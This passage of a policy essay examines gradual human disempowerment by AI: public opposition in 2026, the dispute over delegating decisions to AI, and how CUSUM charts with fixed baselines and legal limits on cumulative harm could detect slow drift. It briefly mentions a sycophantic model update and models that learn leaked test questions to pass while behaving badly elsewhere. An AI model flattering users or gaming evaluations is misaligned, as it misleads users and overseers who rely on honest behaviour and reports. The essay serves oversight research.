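However, people lose the ability to act only late in this process. As long as companies need workers and governments need their taxes, people can strike, vote and pass laws. Disempowerment could continue past this early period only if people approved of the change, opposed the wrong things, or believed that any one country or company would lose too much to competitors by stopping. The hypothesis therefore requires only that people fail to act effectively while they still can, even if they see the danger.

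### Three objections

Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions serve people fairly well, which many critics dispute. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democratic oversight already does nothing to reverse the inequality that private power creates, and that it is "simply delusional" to expect it to control AI companies. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions and found that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with the rich or organized interests. Critics reply that ordinary and rich Americans want the same thing on most issues. If the pessimists are right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but their disapproval is also less likely to protect what they have.

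A more hopeful objection is that AI can help people oversee institutions better. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with other AI systems. For example, a delegate might read a long budget for a citizen and point out the cut that affects her. This could help people notice slow changes and find others who object. But a ministry or a large company could afford far more computing power than most citizens. People would also need to check that their delegates were faithful, and Christiano warns that automated checks are open to the same manipulation as the systems they check.

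Jedlička objects that large losses would provoke resistance. In the formula, this means f could be negative. If each point that people lose in one area leads them to win back half a point in the other, f is −0.5 and a direct loss of 10 points shrinks to about 6.7. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people who lose influence become weaker or fight back.

The people whose jobs AI now threatens include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than nineteenth-century textile workers were. But Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. The United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions, so he doubts that they would all follow the same path to a loss that is "global and permanent". Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that hold back on AI will lose power to those that don't.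 Jedlička grants that protests so far have been too small to stop AI from spreading.

### What people opposed in 2026

A September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

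These people had noticed AI's progress, disliked its pace and could learn from polls like this one that others agreed. But they had no obvious way to act together through a political party. About a fifth trusted the Democrats more on AI, another fifth trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to say that people should stay in control, so their answers don't show what they would give up for it.

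Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, has gone much further. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had counted 28 local restrictions across the country by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026 by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter control. Such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where opponents are already organized, so they exaggerate how one-sided national opinion is. In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), 57% opposed a data center in their own community.

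The opposition then spread from towns to states. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) reports that in June 2026 state bills were struggling while local campaigns won. Maine's legislature had approved a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it. In July, New York became the first state to impose one. The order, described in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026), applies to new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* reports that by September some governments were acting before anyone had proposed a project in their area.

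Residents mostly object to data centers' noise and their use of electricity and water. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% worried about higher electricity costs. Residents' campaigns could still slow AI down, because AI is more expensive to run when computing power is scarce. But most restrictions are local and many are temporary, so companies can build elsewhere or wait.

The country's two largest school districts have also restricted AI. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). These restrictions come closest to organized opposition to the loss of skills, but they protect children who are still learning and don't address adults who may be losing skills they already have.

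Disputes over jobs have had narrower results. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from making them use it. The writers could identify the studios as their opponents and stop work together. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he feared self-driving trucks would take his job, but he can't strike against a company that hasn't built them yet. Jedlička notes that when companies cut jobs, whether AI was the real cause may matter less than whether the public blames it.

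| What people might oppose | Can they see it? | Is it local? | Whom can they blame? | Main results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Yes | Yes | Developers and local officials | Hundreds of local restrictions and New York's pause |
| AI in schools | Yes | Yes | School districts | Bans in the two largest districts |
| Job losses | Yes | Sometimes | Employers, though the cause is often unclear | Contract terms in some industries |
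| The speed of AI development | Mostly through the news | No | A few companies | Disclosure laws and companies' support for a slower pace |
| Delegation of decisions | Seldom | Seldom | Many organizations, each for a small part | Some legal protection, mainly in Europe |
| Loss of skill among adults | Seldom | No | Nobody in particular | Very little |

People have mostly opposed changes that they can see, that affect where they live and that they can blame on someone. There has been little opposition to the delegation of decisions to AI or the loss of human skills, which matter most for gradual disempowerment. In the AP-NORC poll, for example, 10% of adults had used AI to decide how to vote in the midterm elections or planned to. That is a small minority, but voting is one of the main ways citizens control their government.

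People can object to delegated decisions when many decisions arrive at once. In August 2020, after cancelling exams because of the pandemic, the British government used a statistical formula to set grades in England. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government dropped the formula within days. The formula was much simpler than modern AI, but it made decisions about people. Thousands of students received their grades on the same morning and knew which officials to blame.

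European law also gives people some protection even if they don't protest. Since 2018 it has given them a right, with exceptions, not to have a machine alone make important decisions about them. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

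### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Delegation to AI became a subject of public argument in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed people would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Supporters of delegation compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that if machines demonstrably save more lives, it is irrational or even unethical to keep people in charge.

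Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He accused rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by the article, which it had published.

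All of these companies sell systems that automate more and more work, and each benefits from appearing to keep people in charge. The substantive disagreement is about what AI should be allowed to do. Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear in those examples, but gradual disempowerment could happen entirely through tasks. A ministry might first have AI summarize benefit claims, then recommend which ones to refuse, and then write the rules for refusing them. If officials approve almost everything it produces, AI will largely be running the ministry, even though nobody decided that it should.

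Amodei names cases in which companies may need to slow down or stop, including severe job losses and AI that builds its successors without enough human supervision. Anthropic has already delegated much of its programming to Claude. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026. People can still decide what to build, so this doesn't show that they have lost control. But they have to supervise far more code they didn't write.

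Some people in the AI industry expect humans to hand control to AI but don't want it to happen. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports an October lecture in which Ball said the industry largely accepts that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies because people think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company said much the same thing. This resembles the resignation of Facebook users who disliked tracking but saw no point in resisting it. Resignation is more worrying in the AI industry because some of these people are building the technology and could refuse to.

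Ball also suggests why slow delegation gets so little attention. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), the published version of the lecture, he predicts that governments will make much of their AI policy in response to a series of urgent problems, such as newly discovered security flaws. AI executives seem to expect the public to react to emergencies too. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an Axios report that they have privately planned for a revolt after a sudden catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, power or water.

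Talk of a handover to AI may provoke opposition even without a catastrophe, because it leads people to consider many small delegations together and decide whether they want the combined result. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated with such talk for this reason. That same week, Maryland governor Wes Moore said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents."

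### Opposition to a fast change

Opponents have changed where companies can build data centers and whether some students can use AI, but they have had less effect on the pace of development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared China would gain an advantage. By late November, Mills reported, new breakthroughs had convinced insiders that superintelligence was imminent.

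AI has developed too quickly to be a good test of whether slow change escapes opposition. By November 2026, ChatGPT had been out for only four years, and nearly every adult could remember life without it. We would expect a change this fast to cause alarm whether people judge it against a moving baseline or respond to total harm. Delegation to AI has met a quieter response, but this doesn't settle the question either, because delegation is also harder to see, harder to blame on anyone and often useful.

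A slower pace would give people more time to understand AI and write rules for it, but might also let them get used to it.

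## How monitoring can detect cumulative drift

People may get used to a slow change, but they can still detect it by comparing new measurements with one recorded at the start. Factories have relied on this for about a century. A machine that is wearing out makes slightly worse parts each week, though no single part looks alarming. Engineers watch for this with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and show when it strays too far from its baseline. Some environmental laws work in a similar way, and researchers can use both ideas to track AI.

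### Adding up small deviations

The American engineer Walter Shewhart devised the first control chart in 1924. A Shewhart chart triggers an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. Each reading is judged separately, so a reading two standard deviations away triggers no alarm, even if the ten readings before it were just as far off.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published an alternative, the cumulative sum chart or CUSUM, which keeps a running total. After each reading, the total S becomes

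max(0, S + x − k),

where x is how far the reading lies above the baseline, in standard deviations, and k is a small allowance for chance. The alarm sounds when S rises above a limit, h. If nothing has changed, subtracting k each time keeps pulling the total back toward zero. The total can't fall below zero, so a long good spell doesn't hide a later decline.

A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. Suppose a measurement drifts upward by 0.1 standard deviations per period, with no random variation.

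| Period | Distance above the starting level | Change since the previous period | CUSUM with a fixed baseline | Distance above the previous five-period average | CUSUM with that moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The CUSUM with a fixed baseline raises an alarm in period 15, while the measurement doesn't reach the Shewhart chart's three-sigma limit until period 30. Anyone who compares each period only with the previous one sees a change of 0.1 every time and never gets an alarm.

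The last column applies the same CUSUM to deviations from a five-period moving average. As in the earlier arithmetic of moving baselines, the deviation settles at a constant level, here 0.3. This is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the total stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. Switching from a Shewhart chart to a CUSUM brings the alarm forward by 15 periods, but using a moving baseline eliminates it, so the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of statistic. In general, a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss slow change.

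With a fixed baseline, even a very slow drift eventually sets off the CUSUM. At 0.01 standard deviations per period, the alarm comes in period 82, when the measurement has moved by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the faster drift in the table. Slower drift takes longer to detect, but the measurement has moved less when the alarm sounds because the deviations have had more time to add up. People who judge by recent experience, by contrast, are most likely to miss the slowest changes.

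### Noise and false alarms

Measurements vary by chance, so any chart will sometimes signal a change when nothing has changed. Three-sigma limits produce a false alarm for 0.27% of readings, or about one in 370, according to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010). The software company JMP has published the average number of readings before each kind of chart signals a change, using charts that detect changes in both directions, with k at 0.5 and h at 5 for the CUSUM.

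| Sudden, lasting shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly quicker for very large shifts. It is also easier to design and read, which is one reason factories have been slow to give it up.

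The actual wait for a false alarm can, by chance, differ widely from these averages. For a CUSUM that averages about 370 readings between false alarms, SigmaXL, another software company, puts the median at 255, so half of all false alarms come within that many readings.

Noise also shrinks the CUSUM's lead in the earlier comparison. If the readings in the first table varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, a chance high reading would set off the Shewhart chart in about period 18 on average, instead of period 30. The CUSUM would also tend to signal a little earlier, so its lead would be closer to five periods than to fifteen.

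An example from escalator maintenance shows a larger advantage. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) tracks both the time between faults and the repair time. By the 16th observation, its CUSUM was high enough to trigger an alarm even at a threshold that allows only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. A Shewhart chart missed the change even at a threshold that allows one in 50, because no single reading was extreme.

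Nobody can avoid the trade-off between speed and false alarms. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of readings before an alarm, L, on a chart that watches for change in one direction:

L ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²),

where Δ is the size of the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, L is about 938 if nothing has changed and 10.3 after a shift of one standard deviation. Lowering h to 4 brings the second figure down to 8.3, but it brings the first down to 338. The alarm comes two readings sooner, and there are nearly three times as many false ones.

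A more sophisticated formula than the CUSUM is unlikely to help much. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) cites a 1986 proof that, for a given rate of false alarms, the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a sudden shift of 2k. The proof doesn't cover gradual drift, but the paper found that the CUSUM did better, with less effort, than a more complicated chart that also uses past readings.

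### Laws against splitting projects

A developer can keep a large project below a legal size threshold by dividing it into smaller ones, if officials consider each one alone. Since 1985, European law has required an environmental assessment before work starts on projects likely to have significant effects, but governments can set size thresholds that exempt small projects.

Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only on sites of 50 hectares or more. Digging on ten neighbouring sites of 45 hectares each could therefore have destroyed 450 hectares of bog without one. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, digging began in 1994 on an area below the threshold. By the time someone asked about an assessment in 1996, the digging covered more than 50 hectares. Ireland didn't dispute that none of its peat projects had ever been assessed, although machines had greatly increased the amount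 small producers could dig.

In 1999, the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* found that Ireland had broken the law by failing to ensure that developers couldn't avoid assessment by splitting projects. Ireland had objected that the European Commission hadn't proved any abuse of the thresholds. The court replied that it didn't need to wait for damage, because the wording of the Irish rules was defective. This principle is useful for slow harms, which can be hard to prove until they are large.

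Ireland also argued, reasonably, that an assessment could cost more than a small plot would earn. It said the threshold separated commercial extraction from the traditional cutting of turf for fuel. The court accepted that governments may use thresholds, but not ones based on size alone, without regard to a project's location, nature and neighbours.

Later rulings apply the same idea to other projects. A power line longer than 15 kilometres that crosses a border needs an assessment even if less than 15 kilometres of it lies in one of the countries, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement to assess* describes a hotel and ice rink planned for the historic centre of Vienna. The site covered about a tenth of the area at which Austrian law required an assessment, and the court found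 that law incompatible with the European rules.

The principle has limits. In 2022 the court ruled on an oil and gas exploration project that a company had split to stay within Italian size limits. European licensing law didn't forbid the split, as Stangl explains in *'Salami Slicing' of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*. But the court also said that authorities may have to consider the combined environmental effects, according to *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), the European Commission's digest of the case law. It is also hard to know how often developers get away with splitting, but *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment* (2016), which focuses on Spain, concludes that the practice is much more common than people generally accept.

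Ireland changed its law after the ruling, but the European Commission's *June infringements package* (2026) says that enforcement didn't follow. The state-owned peat company and some private operators on large sites have stopped cutting, but on sites below 50 hectares, a lot of cutting continues without permission or assessment. The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court over failure to stop illegal peat* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying the sector "does not operate within planning or environmental laws". In June 2026, 27 years after the first judgment, the Commission decided to take Ireland back to court.

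### A limited allowance for pollution

Under the US Clean Air Act, a national standard sets a ceiling for each pollutant, but a ceiling alone would let clean air get steadily worse until it reached the limit. Where the air is still clean, the law therefore also sets an increment, which EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* (2015) defines as the most that pollution may rise above a baseline concentration.

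Suppose the air in a valley starts with 5 units of a pollutant, the rules allow an increase of 4, and each new factory adds 0.5. Eight factories use up the allowed increase. The ninth can't get a permit unless somebody reduces pollution elsewhere, even though it would pollute no more than the first. If officials instead measured each increase from the pollution level on the day a factory applied, they would see a rise of only 0.5 each time and could keep approving factories until the valley reached the national ceiling.

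The rule also applies when a state revises its air quality plan. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, if a revision would worsen the air relative to the baseline, the state must show that it won't push pollution past the increment, so the state can't just relax its plan a little each year.

In practice, the baseline date depends on the pollutant and the size of the source. Under the Idaho Administrative Code's *Baselines for Prevention of Significant Deterioration*, changes at large sources count against the increment for sulphur dioxide if made after January 1975, and against the one for fine particles if made after October 2010. Changes at smaller sources count only after the first large polluter in an area completes a permit application. Smaller sources can add pollution for years before then, and it becomes part of the baseline.

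The effects of small sources can also add up after the baseline date. In 2010, EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* set the increments for fine particles, along with screening levels that exempted projects with small effects from full analysis. Enough of these projects could together exceed the increment. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the automatic exemption, after the agency conceded that it needed more discretion to examine such cases.

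### Cumulative effects in US reviews after 2025

Outside air permits, the United States has moved away from adding up small harms. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions, though they don't have to choose the least harmful option. For decades, government-wide rules required them to include cumulative effects, the combined result of actions that may each be minor. The first Trump administration removed the requirement in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

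In February 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality scrapped the government-wide rules, a decision it made final in January 2026. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that NEPA doesn't require agencies to consider the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. Harvard's environmental and energy law program lists these changes in a timeline. By August 2026 most of the new agency rules had narrowed the effects that officials must analyse, according to the program's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026).

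The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) allow the department's bureaus to analyse the effects of separate projects but don't require it. Bureaus may also combine several exclusions, which exempt types of action that normally do little harm. An action made of smaller parts can then skip detailed study if an exclusion covers each part, unless officials find extraordinary circumstances.

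WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026) reports that the department says it wants to focus on foreseeable effects with a close causal link to the decision. This has some merit, since long reviews delay useful projects as well as harmful ones, and an official who must study every distant consequence may study none of them well. But if each bureau looks only at its own project, it may be nobody's job to add up the effects of all of them.

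Guidance from April 2026 lets agencies cite past reviews as evidence that a type of action normally does no significant harm. The previous guidance required them to monitor completed projects first, to find out whether those reviews had been right. Without that check, officials may repeat the same small error in every new review.

### Rerunning old tests on new AI models

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in place when it released its flattering update in April 2025. The most direct remedy is to keep a fixed set of questions, a fixed scoring method and the results for every earlier version. Suppose random variation gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 points, and flattery rises by half a point with each update. No update would look worrying compared with the one before. A CUSUM chart, which accumulates deviations from the original model's score, would raise an alarm at the eighth update,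 when flattery had risen by 4 points.

OpenAI has since begun to report such results. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the main model had scored 0.052 on its sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's chief executive had called the baseline model too sycophantic. Scores for the 2024 models would show whether GPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT used to be, or only less sycophantic than it had recently become.

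An archived test can also correctly detect a change but mislead people about what changed. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked two versions of GPT-4, from March and June, whether various numbers were prime. They first reported that accuracy had fallen from 98% to 2%. But every number on the list was prime. When other computer scientists tried numbers that weren't, they found that the March version called almost everything prime and the June version almost nothing. GPT-4's usual answer had changed, and it had probably never been good at the task.

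Researchers also need the old models, because a question first asked in 2028 has no archived answers from 2025. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model it has publicly released. It can therefore run new tests on old versions of Claude, but outsiders can do so only if Anthropic lets them.

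Written rules need an archive too, such as the public version history of Anthropic's safety policy. A change log helps most if it shows the total difference from the first version as well as the latest edits, because few readers will work through eight revisions to find it themselves.

### Following the same people

Researchers can study how models affect the people who use them, which tests of the models can't show, by questioning or testing the same people repeatedly. This is called a panel. A panel can distinguish a loss of ability from a change in who answered, whereas with a new sample each year, either could explain a fall in average skill.

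The questions matter as much as the sample. The Yorkshire birdwatching survey showed why it is risky to ask people how things used to be. Asking whether they feel dependent on AI has a similar weakness, because their idea of dependence may change. It is safer to give them an equivalent task each year, such as writing a letter or checking a budget without AI. Some measures could be yes-or-no, as with the frozen lake. One example is whether a hospital department can still work for a day with its AI switched off.

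The Pew Research Center has asked American adults the same question about AI since 2021, using a large standing panel. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. This suggests that people hadn't simply got used to AI. But the question measures attitudes, which can change for reasons unrelated to harm.

A 2025 study of Polish doctors came closer to measuring lost skill. Four clinics had introduced an AI system that helps find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the system, the share in which doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterward. The earlier records provided a fixed baseline, so the researchers could detect the decline even if nobody had noticed it at the time. However, the study had no comparison group of doctors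 who had never used the system, so differences in patients or workload might explain some of the drop.

A comparison group helps to separate the effect of AI from everything else that is changing. The calculation is

(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁),

where A₁ and A₂ are the scores of frequent AI users before and after, and B₁ and B₂ are those of people who use it little. If users fall from 70 to 62 and the others fall from 70 to 67, the difference is −5. A study of the users alone would have blamed AI for a drop of 8.

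Economists in Denmark used a similar method to study pay. They combined surveys of about 25,000 workers in occupations that AI seemed likely to affect with official records of earnings and hours. By 2024 chatbots had made no significant difference to either, and the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than a percent or two. This is evidence against a large early effect on pay, but it doesn't show how chatbots affected skills or what happened after 2024.

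People who avoid AI may differ from those who use it in age, income or temperament, so the two groups might have drifted apart even without it. AI can also affect people who don't use it, for example if their colleagues, doctors and newspapers do. The group of people who don't use AI is also shrinking. School districts offer one of the better remaining comparisons, because new restrictions in New York and Los Angeles mean that similar children will grow up with different access to AI in class. But many will use it at home, which would hide part of any effect.

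Measuring more often can also detect drift sooner. A period in the first table could be a day or a year. If a skill declines by 0.1 standard deviations a year, an annual survey would take 15 years to set off the CUSUM, while monthly readings of equal precision would take about eight years. But frequent testing costs more and may annoy participants, and practice can improve their scores enough to hide a decline.

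### Making someone responsible for the alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody has to respond to it. A complete rule would specify the measure, its baseline date, the level that triggers action, and who must do what by when. It helps to settle these terms before the results arrive, because people who set the limit afterwards know whom it will inconvenience.

Air permits come fairly close to a binding limit on cumulative change. A regulation sets the increment, which is the most that pollution may rise above a baseline, and the permitting agency must refuse a factory that would exceed it. AI companies set their own thresholds and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its rule on pausing.

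Outsiders could instead control the alarm thresholds. A regulator or an independent trust might keep the archived tests and have the power to delay an update until the company explained an alarm. Embedded evaluators could provide the measurements. State laws that require companies to report serious incidents may not help much, because a slow rise in flattery or dependence might never cause one.

A rule could require the responsible body to act on an alarm without requiring it to reverse the change. For example, the body might have 30 days to repeat the test and then have to publish an explanation or restrict the product. Such a rule would be easier to defend than an automatic ban, because many alarms will turn out to be false or harmless.

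### Costs and mistakes

Choosing the baseline date is partly a political decision, because companies and campaigners will each prefer the date that suits them. The starting date can greatly change the result, as it did in the estimates for northern cod. For AI, a baseline from early 2022 would describe life before ChatGPT, but few people were measuring how well adults could write or plan without help. A baseline from 2026 would be easier to measure but would treat several years of change as normal. Publishing results against two or three dates would make the choice less important and show readers how much the results depend on it.

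Tests also become less useful over time. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model may learn to pass the test while behaving badly elsewhere. Once every model scores 99%, the test can register little further improvement, though it can still reveal a decline. Researchers can keep some questions secret and run a new test alongside the old one for a while before replacing it. But if each replacement inflates scores by one point, the baseline will have drifted by ten points after ten replacements.

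Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. A team that tracks 100 independent measures every month, each with an average of 370 readings between false alarms, should expect a false alarm about every four months. If it also tracks each measure separately for ten age groups, it will get nearly three a month. Staff who repeatedly investigate and find nothing may start to ignore the alarms, including real ones. It is better to choose a few important measures in advance and raise the alarm limits on the rest.

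Some alarms will correctly detect drift that is harmless. Most adults do less mental arithmetic than their grandparents did, and few of them want to go back. Monitoring can show that small changes have added up to a large one, but people have to decide whether the change is bad.

Monitoring people can also intrude on their privacy. Panels can limit this by asking for consent and collecting test scores instead of transcripts, but people with more to hide may be less likely to agree.

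Finally, a government or company can abolish a monitor that has become inconvenient. The new rules let US agencies stop calculating cumulative effects, so they didn't have to dispute any particular finding about them. Critics could see this change immediately because it was public, but they may find it harder to see the gradual damage that the calculations would have revealed.
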